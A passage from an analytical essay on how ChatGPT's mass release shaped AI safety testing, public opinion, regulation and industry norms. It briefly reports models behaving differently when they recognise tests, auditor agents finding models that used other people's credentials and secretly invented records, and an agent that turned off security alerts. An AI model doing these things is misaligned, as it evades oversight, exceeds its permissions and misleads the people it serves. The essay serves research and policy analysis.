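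For 11 of the 20 faults, simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rate more accurately than assuming no change from the previous model, but it was no better on the team's main measure of average accuracy. It was more accurate for eight of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only three of the other nine. Since a developer most needs warning of large changes, simulation is more useful than its average accuracy suggests. But the developer cannot know before the release which rates will change that much, so it also has to deal with simulation's false alarms.

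The timing of the forecasts is another reason for caution. The team filed its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the method and replaced them on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The researchers later corrected errors in the comparison figures. Simulation did not beat the previous rates by a statistically significant margin in any of these versions.

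### Does the model know that it is being tested?

Deployment simulation has a clearer advantage in realism. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behaviour came from tests or from real use. In every group of conventional tests, it classified at least 98.9% of the records as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. Some of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

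In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 considered who might be overseeing it in 62% to 76% of samples from tests designed to reveal deception or cheating, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. The rate in simulations was again close to the rate in real conversations.

Realistic tests are harder to build for models that do more than talk. A coding agent, which carries out software tasks by itself, may run hundreds of commands that depend on files and websites. OpenAI cannot safely let an unreleased model run these commands on live systems, because the test could cause the damage it was meant to predict. Instead, another language model simulates the responses to the commands. OpenAI gave this second model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to some services. A judging model then tried to tell the simulated work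 from the real work. It mistook the simulation for real work 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, about the rate expected from guessing.

OpenAI has also used the method on its later models. The company simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a note by the analyst firm Futurum Group. But better models may notice inconsistencies in invented responses. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that simulation therefore faces the same difficulty as other tests, and that a setting which seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

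### The need for earlier users

Deployment simulation reduces the exposure needed to test a later model, but it depends on people having used an earlier one. OpenAI could not have used it fully before ChatGPT's launch, because the company had requests from GPT-3's customers but no large record of ordinary people talking to a chatbot about homework, their health or their marriages.

Old conversations are also a poor guide to how people will use new abilities. If a new model can book travel or manage money, few people will have asked the previous one to do so. Even without new abilities, use changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a fault often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of this.

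Public data make the method less dependent on a mass release. The WildChat dataset contains a million conversations, collected between April 2023 and May 2024 from people who agreed to have them published without names in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three newer models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have more of a given fault, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

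This is a fairly good result for conversations two or three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, also found that WildChat revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, although nobody in 2023 could have had that fault in mind. So volunteers' conversations can reveal faults that appear only in later models.

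OpenAI could have run a programme like WildChat in 2022, offering free access to volunteers who agreed to let researchers study their conversations, and opened ChatGPT to everyone only after examining the results. This might not have worked as well as WildChat, whose volunteers arrived after ChatGPT had made chatbots familiar. People who had never seen a chatbot might have asked simpler questions. The volunteers would still have been exposed to a system whose risks had not been measured, but they would have agreed to it, and there would have been far fewer of them.

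WildChat has gaps that a better programme could avoid. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained only one or two messages from the user, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Errors were about 37 times larger for the faults most closely connected with agents' work than for the others. Sheahan and Carroll also suspected that people who volunteer to publish their conversations would leave out more sensitive ones. A programme could keep the conversations private and study people for longer.

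### Finding faults that are too rare to sample

OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure faults rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A million replayed conversations would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 10 million. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate how often very rare faults occur without waiting for them to happen by chance.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate how likely each test question is to produce a particular bad answer. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as they add questions, so they extrapolate to predict how high it would be in a much larger set. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. If this held in general, a test with 30,000 questions could give some warning of what 30 million would produce.

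Another approach divides a rare event into less rare steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that sets levels of closeness to the event and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each level from the one before. If each of seven steps has a probability of one in 10, for example, the whole event has a probability of one in 10 million, but a researcher can measure each step with a modest number of samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use signals from inside the model to identify unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, and spend more computing time on those.

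These methods need no users, but a researcher has to define the event they are looking for. They suit questions such as whether a model will ever explain how to make a dangerous chemical. They would have been less helpful for finding long conversations that reinforce delusions, because nobody had described that failure well enough to search for it.

OpenAI also uses what it calls auditor agents, AI systems that change tasks and settings to look for misbehaviour. These agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. This search is more open-ended, but finding a failure this way does not show how often it would occur in ordinary use.

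### Trials, panels and outside testers

No simulation can measure what a chatbot does to a person's life, because it produces only replies. Researchers need people for that, though not very many. A randomised trial in late 2022 would have had an advantage that is difficult to recreate now, because almost nobody in the comparison group would have used a similar chatbot. The number of people needed depends mainly on the size and rarity of the effect. The following figures give an 80% chance of detecting each effect at the usual level of statistical significance:

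| Effect of having the chatbot | People needed in each of two groups |
|---|---|
| Average loneliness changes by 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect | 400 |
| Average loneliness changes by 0.1 standard deviations | 1,600 |
| Share of people with a serious problem rises from 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| Share of people with a serious problem rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |

A six-month trial with 2,300 people in each group could have detected a fairly common form of dependence. Paying every participant $50 a month would have cost OpenAI about $1.4 million, and the trial would have taken no longer than OpenAI later spent making GPT-4 safer. But it would have been too small to detect a doubling of a harm that affects one person in 10,000, which would have required nearly half a million people.

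A paid panel is simpler than a trial. A developer could recruit people of different ages, incomes and levels of education, give them the chatbot and question them regularly. Without a comparison group, the developer could not be sure what the chatbot had caused, but it could learn how people's use changed. Ratings and complaints miss most people who stop using a product, but the developer could ask panel members who stopped why they did.

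An opt-in test group can be much larger, because people join to get early access. They know the product is unfinished, and the developer can close the group if something goes wrong. But keen early users may be less cautious than other people, or better at spotting mistakes.

A company's own staff can also use a model before the public does. Through internal use, OpenAI found that an agent had turned off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages and it took this to include the alerts. But OpenAI acknowledges that internal use reflects how its researchers work, so what it learns may not apply elsewhere. Staff use is an especially poor guide to how lonely teenagers use a chatbot.

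Outside researchers can look for faults that a developer has missed or has little reason to publicise. OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has worked with outside testers who run their own tests, review its methods, or try the model on work in their own field. Its examples of risks for independent testing are biological weapons, cyberattacks, scheming and AI that improves itself. These could cause very serious harm, but the examples do not include emotional dependence or lost learning.

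Some lessons do not require a public product. Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, while it was still holding back its chatbot, Claude.

### Do volunteers behave like the public?

Defenders of mass release can reply that volunteers behave differently from the public. They know that someone is watching, so they may avoid embarrassing subjects. They may use a chatbot because the researchers asked them to, and only for as long as they have to. In the four-week trial, even the heaviest user spent far less time with the chatbot than two of ChatGPT's first testers reportedly did.

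The people at greatest risk may also be missing from a trial. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one in 100 people with a particular illness, and 1% of the public has this illness. The overall rate of harm is then one in 10,000, and a trial of 30,000 people would probably include a case. If only 0.1% of volunteers have the illness, the rate among them falls to one in 100,000, and the trial would need 300,000 people to be as likely to include a case.

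Researchers can partly solve this by recruiting more people from the groups they are worried about. A trial of 300 people with the illness would have the same 95% chance of seeing a case. But an ethics committee might refuse to let researchers give an untested chatbot to people with a history of psychosis, or might require close supervision that would prevent some of the harm. A public release exposes these people without that protection. This is hard to defend as a better way to learn, because developers avoid the ethical problem only by not checking who is at risk.

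A mass release also produces less knowledge than one might expect from its number of users. To check its forecasts for GPT-5.4, OpenAI sampled about 700,000 conversations from two weeks of use. ChatGPT had handled about 18 billion messages a week the previous summer. At that rate, even if only 1% of messages had gone to models of this kind, OpenAI would have examined about one in 500. A programme in which 50,000 volunteers had 14 conversations each would have produced a sample of the same size. Users whose conversations were not sampled could still contribute by complaining, inventing jailbreaks or going to a journalist, but these channels work best for faults that people dislike.

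The argument that smaller trials would not have been enough is strongest for effects that depend on how many other people use the technology. Researchers can give a chatbot to half the pupils in a class, but their classmates may then borrow it. They can avoid this by giving it to whole schools and comparing them with others. Even then, a few dozen schools would not lead universities to change their admissions or employers to change whom they hire.

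## Did public use prepare society and its lawmakers?

After ChatGPT's release, public awareness of AI grew much faster than people's ability to judge its answers or governments' capacity to act on its dangers. Society needs all three to adapt, which OpenAI argues early release gives it time to do. The release helped make Americans worried about AI within months, but years of chatbot use seem to have taught people much less about when to believe the answers. Governments soon held hearings and set up new institutions, but American states took about three years to pass laws protecting children from companion chatbots.

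### Worry rose before most people had tried a chatbot

Most Americans had heard of ChatGPT within six months of its launch, according to a survey by the polling organisation Pew Research Center that VentureBeat cited in May 2023. Since 2021, Pew has asked American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel (Pew Research Center, 2026). The table shows the percentage who felt more concerned than excited. The figures for age groups come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), and the last column comes from separate surveys reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

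| Survey on concern | All adults | Aged 18 to 29 | Aged 50 to 64 | Had used ChatGPT that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% | – |
| December 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% | – |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% | 18% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% | 23% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% | 34% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% | 44% |

Pew worded its first question on concern and its latest one on ChatGPT slightly differently from the others. Neither change explains why concern had hardly moved by mid-December 2022, two weeks after the launch, and then rose by 14 points in less than eight months.

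That timing fits ChatGPT well, but the worry probably came more from news coverage than from people's own conversations with it. Concern rose at least as much among people over 50, who use ChatGPT least, as among people under 30. Only 18% of adults had used it in 2023, and although that share more than doubled over the next three years, overall concern stayed the same.

Although the total has held steady, concern has risen since 2023 by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Most young adults use chatbots, and they may have learned something worrying from doing so. But they have also become more worried about work. The share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years.

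A much smaller release might therefore have alerted the public too if journalists had covered it, but they might have paid less attention to a chatbot their readers could not try.

### Can users tell when a chatbot is wrong?

Chatbot users often get no signal that an answer is wrong, so using a chatbot may not teach them when to trust it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants saw a model's answers to difficult questions, with its explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The study measured how often a person was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50% and perfect judgement 100%. Participants scored about 59% to 60%, while the probabilities inside the models, which users do not normally see, scored 75% to 78%.

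Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. People judged the answers better when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, for example when the model said it was unsure when its confidence was low. Developers can make that change without waiting for users to gain experience. The models tested are now old. Most participants knew little about the subjects, but people often ask chatbots about things they don't know.

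*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from repeated use. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers told some chatbots to always argue for the correct answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they did not learn to tell the two apart, and the unhelpful chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time.

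These percentages do not describe everyday use, because ordinary chatbots are not designed to give wrong answers and five conversations give people little experience. The result about feedback matters more. A programmer soon finds out when code doesn't run, but someone who asks a history question may never learn that the answer was wrong, so even a thousand such conversations could leave her no better at judging the next one.

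Reading more of a chatbot's output may not help either. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), people tried to predict how a chatbot would behave, and their predictions became less accurate after they had seen its replies. Many people also misunderstand how chatbots work. In a survey by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, 45% of respondents thought a tool like ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script. People who believe either of these things have little reason to expect a chatbot to invent a court case.

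Teaching seems to work better than exposure alone. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a workshop improved how students used a chatbot in a science task, though students' ratings of their own skill did not predict how well they did. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who scored higher on chatbot literacy did better when the chatbot was wrong, while people who trusted chatbots more did worse.

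Surveys of trust are less consistent. In an American poll reported by Fortune (2024), only 8% of adults thought chatbots' answers were always or often factual. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 and found that between 63% and 70% trusted the accuracy of chatbots at least somewhat on health, elections, legal matters and other public topics. The two surveys do not show that trust rose, because they covered different countries and asked different questions. The British sample also came from an online panel in which 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in another British study from 2026.

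About half of Americans who get news from chatbots say they at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate, according to Pew Research Center. But none of these polls can show whether the answers people distrust are actually wrong.

### How governments responded in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, asked developers in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, signed it. VentureBeat reported that Bengio had called ChatGPT a "wake-up call", so the release influenced at least one important signatory. But a limited release could have had the same effect on a researcher like Bengio. The letter also appeared about a week after GPT-4, and its proposed limit was based on a model's power, not its number of users. No leading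 developer announced such a pause.

Public use more directly influenced the hearing that a US Senate subcommittee held on 16 May 2023, where Sam Altman testified. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened it by playing an AI imitation of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He needed no special access to ChatGPT, because anyone could use it. He also said Congress should act because it had failed to deal with social media in time, a reason that had nothing to do with chatbots. Altman proposed a federal agency to license the most powerful models, but Congress has not created one.

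Britain built more lasting capacity. In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million taskforce on general-purpose models, and named ChatGPT as an example. That November, 11 months after ChatGPT's launch, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Its staff cannot block a model's release, but they test frontier models, sometimes before release, so the government no longer has to rely entirely on developers for information about them.

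ChatGPT's popularity probably made it easier to fund the institute. But ministers also wanted Britain to lead in AI, and prominent scientists and developers were warning them about much more powerful systems. The institute has concentrated on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which most people would never have come across by using ChatGPT.

The European Union went furthest, partly because it had started early. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, basing a system's duties mainly on its intended use. A chatbot with no defined use fitted this scheme badly. EU governments had noticed the problem before ChatGPT existed, and the joint position they adopted six days after its launch already included rules for general-purpose systems. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed stricter duties for the underlying models, and negotiators agreed on a final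 version that December.

ChatGPT's release can therefore explain why the rules became more important and more detailed, but not why lawmakers were considering them in the first place. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, 32 months after the release, and the Act lets the Commission enforce them with fines from August 2026.

In the United States, President Biden ordered developers in October 2023 to share safety test results for the most powerful models with the government. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. By December 2025, 31 months after Altman's testimony, politicians in Washington were arguing about whether to stop the states from making their own AI rules.

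### Forty months to protect minors

The delay between exposure and protection is measurable for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or role play. Character.AI, the service that Sewell Setzer used, opened to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. The table shows calendar months since Character.AI's opening.

| Event | Date | Months since Character.AI opened |
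|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer, aged 14, dies by suicide | February 2024 | 17 |
| His mother's lawsuit makes the case widely known | October 2024 | 25 |
| The Federal Trade Commission opens its inquiry | September 2025 | 36 |
| New York's law on AI companions takes effect | November 2025 | 38 |
| California's SB 243 takes effect | January 2026 | 40 |
| Companies must start reporting under SB 243 | July 2027 | 58 |

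The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The inquiry does not itself require the companies to change their products.

SB 243 requires any company that offers a companion chatbot in California to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that the chatbot is an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue.

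Lawmakers were responsible for less than half of the 40 months. Seventeen months passed before Setzer's death and another eight before most people heard of it. The bill's sponsor introduced it three months after the lawsuit, and it took effect a year after that, which is quick for legislation. The longest part of the delay came earlier, while children were using the product and nobody with the power to act was looking for harm.

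The interval also depends on the starting point. It was 37 months from ChatGPT's launch to SB 243, and about eight years from the public launch of Replika, the companion app that later worried some of OpenAI's staff, to New York's law. In March 2023, a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had confided in a chatbot on another app, so lawmakers could have had a warning 19 months before Setzer's case became public.

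Italy's data protection authority restricted Replika in February 2023, citing risks to minors, before it acted against ChatGPT. It could act without waiting for a death because it already had a law and the staff to enforce it. Mass use had given American lawmakers no comparable law or staff, and evidence from bereaved parents eventually moved them to act. Setzer's mother publicly supported SB 243, and she and Adam Raine's father testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025.

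Character.AI stopped offering open-ended conversations to users under 18 in November 2025, a month after two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors nationwide.

### Does familiarity make chatbots harder to restrict?

Critics of mass release can argue that it protects the product more than the public, because once hundreds of millions of people use language models for work, school and companionship, any politician who restricts them takes something away from voters.

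The best evidence for this comes from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 and vetoed a stricter bill the same day. The vetoed bill would have stopped companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers. Newsom said the bill might amount to a complete ban on minors' use of these products, and that young people had to learn to use AI safely because it was already shaping the world. He could hardly have made the second argument if chatbots had still been a small experiment.

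Young voters' views also give the critics some support. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Fox News, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which 69% of voters under 30 considered AI regulation urgent, compared with 84% of those aged 65 and over. Two-thirds of the younger group put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, compared with 88% of the older group. Younger people use chatbots more and may have more to lose from restrictions, though the age groups differ in many other ways.

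Even so, large majorities of both groups wanted regulation, and rising use has not made the public as a whole more relaxed about AI. When Gottfried and colleagues surveyed Americans in February 2026, 63% thought that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. In an AP-NORC poll reported in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 64% thought it was advancing too quickly, and about eight in 10 said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

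People can find AI useful and still worry about it. In Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), 45% of voters under 30 said AI had helped them personally, and 28% said it had harmed them. But a few months later, Pew found that most adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a September poll in which very few Americans wanted AI stopped completely. They mostly cited competition with China and the hope of scientific and medical breakthroughs rather than the chatbots they used themselves, which suggests that familiarity was not the main reason for their view. The Annenberg Public Policy Center similarly found that 57% of Americans expected AI to benefit medical research, while only 17% expected it to benefit mental health and well-being.

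The fight over state laws points to obstacles to regulation other than voters' attachment to chatbots. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for 10 years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a larger bill. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports that a Republican congressman then proposed a temporary version. It also cites a poll for Demand Progress, a group that campaigns against such bans, in which most Democratic and independent voters said they would be less likely to support a Democrat who backed one. In December Trump nevertheless ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Supporters of these measures argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies down and help China.

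Mass use may obstruct regulation more through money than through voters. The boom that ChatGPT started gave developers and investors the means and a strong reason to influence politics. In August 2025 some of them, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured lighter regulation. European governments had felt similar pressure in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect their own start-ups.

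Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. But this distrust probably reflects party loyalty as much as experience with AI. Trump returned to office between the two surveys, and distrust fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats.

Familiarity with chatbots seems to have made it hard to take them away from people, but not to impose duties on the companies that offer them. California rejected a near-ban for children but accepted reminders, crisis procedures and a right to sue. A slower release would have exposed fewer children in the 40 months before SB 243, but it might also have delayed the law, since legislators acted only after families could show them the harm.

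## Did the release set a norm, and does it still hold?

By the middle of 2023, early public release had become the default for chatbots, and ChatGPT's success was one of the main reasons. The riskiest part of OpenAI's launch was opening to everyone on the first day, and most rivals let people in gradually instead. In 2026 developers began to restrict or cancel some of their most capable models, mainly because those models could attack computer systems or did more than users had authorised. OpenAI still planned to give its new flagship to paying ChatGPT users within days of launch.

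### Google's alarm and the first rivals

Google's leaders treated ChatGPT as an emergency, calling it a "code red". In a memo quoted in CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors*, the company told the team behind its LaMDA model to put a response to ChatGPT ahead of other projects. By January 2023 employees were testing a chatbot called Apprentice Bard.

Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its process for assessing and reducing possible harms, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). The Times added that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. At Meta, employees circulated memos urging the company to approve AI products faster.

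Google announced Bard on 6 February (Fortune, 2023), and Microsoft presented its Bing chatbot the next day. An advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google's leaders had feared this kind of embarrassment when they kept LaMDA back, but they went ahead with Bard.

Some Google employees thought Bard was unsafe. *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by Insurance Journal, reports that one employee who tested Bard called it "a pathological liar" and another wrote that its suggestions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. Google overruled a risk assessment in March, according to Tech.co's *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI*. Two of the company's product reviewers tried to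 stop the launch, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Google told the New York Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates.

Bard's release was indeed limited at first. On 21 March Google opened a waitlist, as Liedtke (2023), in *Google just opened up a waitlist for its ‘Bard’ chatbot*, reported. Other developers also began with restricted access:

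| Chatbot | Launch | Access at first | Opened to the general public | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 30 November 2022 | Anyone with an account | 30 November 2022 | 0 |
| Bing (Microsoft) | 7 February 2023 | Limited preview | 4 May 2023 | 86 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 14 March 2023 | Mainly businesses, on request | 11 July 2023, in the US and UK | 119 |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 16 March 2023 | People with invitation codes | 31 August 2023 | 168 |
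| Bard (Google) | 21 March 2023 | Waitlist in the US and UK | 10 May 2023, in most countries | 50 |

Every rival in the table therefore took longer than OpenAI to let the public in, but all did within six months. A waitlist is not necessarily a staged release like GPT-2's. Microsoft did learn something from its preview, since it limited the length of Bing's conversations. Baidu, the Chinese search company, waited instead for the government to approve Ernie Bot under rules for public chatbots that China introduced in August 2023.

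In February 2023 Meta instead gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA models, and someone leaked them online about a week later. In March, researchers at Stanford turned the smallest of these models into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600, partly by training it on answers from an OpenAI model. They took their public demo down within days, citing its cost and its false answers, but their method remained available. In July Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for almost anyone to download and use commercially. After that a small company could offer a chatbot without training a large model itself, and Meta could not withdraw Llama 2 if it turned out to be harmful.

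### Anthropic holds Claude back

Anthropic could have released a chatbot before OpenAI did. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began offering Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models narrowed.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later explained on a podcast why the company had waited to release Claude, as reported in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). He said the company had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He called waiting "very commercially expensive" because Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI, but thought that "probably the world gained a few months".

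Amodei has an interest in presenting the delay as a sacrifice. Anthropic was a young company in 2022 and might have struggled to run a popular free service. But the company gave much the same reason for the delay in 2023, so he did not invent it after ChatGPT succeeded.

His modest estimate of the gain seems about right. When several developers can build a chatbot, the one that is ready first can delay the public's first encounter only until another releases its own. Anthropic could have delayed that encounter by at most the time between the spring of 2022 and 30 November, minus the months it would have needed to prepare a product.

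In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner asked what such restraint tells outsiders. Governments and rivals have little reason to believe a company that merely promises to be careful. They have more reason to believe a "costly signal", a statement or action for which the company will pay a price if it does not follow through. The report describes four ways to create one:

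- **Tying hands:** making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs:** paying at the start, for example by building a test facility.
- **Installment costs:** accepting a cost that continues into the future, such as long-term verification.
- **Reducible costs:** paying at the start for something that may later repay the expense, such as a model whose workings are easier to interpret.

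Imbrie and his colleagues classed Anthropic's delay as an installment cost, because the company gave up possible revenue for as long as it held Claude back. They thought the delay made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible, and that the company had avoided the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to set off.

They also considered the system card, or safety report, that OpenAI published with GPT-4. Researchers valued the document, but ChatGPT's release four months earlier had already influenced rivals more, because the product seemed to be winning customers. OpenAI's later candour about risk did little to slow them.

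Toner was on OpenAI's board when the report came out, so she was criticising a company she helped oversee. The New York Times reported that Altman complained to her about the report in the weeks before the board dismissed him.

Anthropic made a sacrifice by delaying its chatbot's release, but the delay was a weak signal to other companies. Few outsiders knew in 2022 that Anthropic had a chatbot, so its rivals could hardly follow its example. By the time Anthropic explained the delay, Google and Microsoft had already announced their chatbots.

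### Why waiting is expensive

A popular chatbot brings in subscription revenue and makes investors more willing to fund its developer. The developer can spend that money on the computing power it needs to train better models and serve more people. Better models then attract more users. A rival that waits to release its own chatbot has less to spend on computing power and may also lose customers who have got used to another product.

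OpenAI's figures fit this description. In January 2026 its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, published the company's annualised revenue, the amount it would earn in a year at its current rate, alongside its computing capacity:

| End of year | Annualised revenue | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | 0.2 gigawatts |
| 2024 | $6 billion | 0.6 gigawatts |
| 2025 | Over $20 billion | About 1.9 gigawatts |

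OpenAI's revenue and computing power both grew roughly tenfold in two years, or about 3.2 times a year. A rival following the same revenue curve six months behind would have only about 56% of OpenAI's revenue at any given moment (1 ÷ √3.2). Revenue and computing power probably each increase the other, though the figures do not show which caused which. Revenue helps to pay for computing power, and Friar argued that OpenAI could have earned more with more computing power.

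Spending plans add to the pressure. In late 2025 CSET put OpenAI's revenue at roughly $13 billion a year, but the company had committed to hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing capacity and had to increase its income greatly to pay for it. A new frontier model also earns the most while competitors have nothing as good, so each extra week of testing shortens its most profitable period.

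But a developer that waits can catch up. In August 2026 Reuters cited a source who put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, while a report that month put OpenAI's at just over $40 billion. The two companies may count revenue differently, and a later report put OpenAI's near $70 billion. Still, Anthropic recovered from its late start by selling mainly to businesses and programmers. Waiting in 2022 may have lost it the consumer market but not the wider competition. No company could have counted on this outcome when deciding whether to wait.

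Competition has also affected the companies' safety rules. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might relax some of its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to make it only if the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. In February 2026 Anthropic removed a binding commitment to halt development from its policy, as Tech Newsday noted.

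### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week with newer models, and one current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

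OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its testing more efficient, and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This answer is reasonable for some faults, because if a computer can put 100,000 questions to a model overnight, a developer gains nothing by spreading them over three months.

Automation helps less when testers do not know what they are looking for. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. More computing power also cannot shorten a six-month study of how a chatbot affects people.

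GPT-4 is also a favorable starting point for the comparison, because the time spent on it was unusual even at OpenAI. The company launched ChatGPT after it had finished training GPT-4, and spent only about two weeks preparing ChatGPT for release. Some later models were smaller changes to existing ones, which may need less testing than a new frontier model. But if a company releases a new version every month or two, its testers cannot spend six months on each one unless they work on several at once.

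Two releases from the same spring are further signs of this. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. In both cases people were using the models before outsiders could read about the tests, though this doesn't show how much testing the companies did.

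### How much did this one launch cause?

Public chatbots were coming even without ChatGPT. Character.AI opened to the public two months earlier. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on a chatbot at Google that the company was too cautious to release. Fox Business's *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that Google's Bard used some of the technology they had worked on there.

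Microsoft was also planning to release a chatbot, over employees' objections, before anyone outside OpenAI had used ChatGPT. According to Communications Today, ethicists and other employees at the company objected to the underlying technology about ten months before Google's reviewers objected to Bard, which puts their warnings in the spring of 2022. They feared it could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking.

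Google had people testing a similar writing assistant before ChatGPT appeared, but it limited access (O'Brien, 2023, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*). The evidence that ChatGPT changed Google's timetable is strong, because managers named ChatGPT in their instructions to the LaMDA team. The evidence that it influenced Meta's release of open weights is weaker, because Meta had already published the weights of a large model called OPT in May 2022, and other groups had published theirs even earlier.

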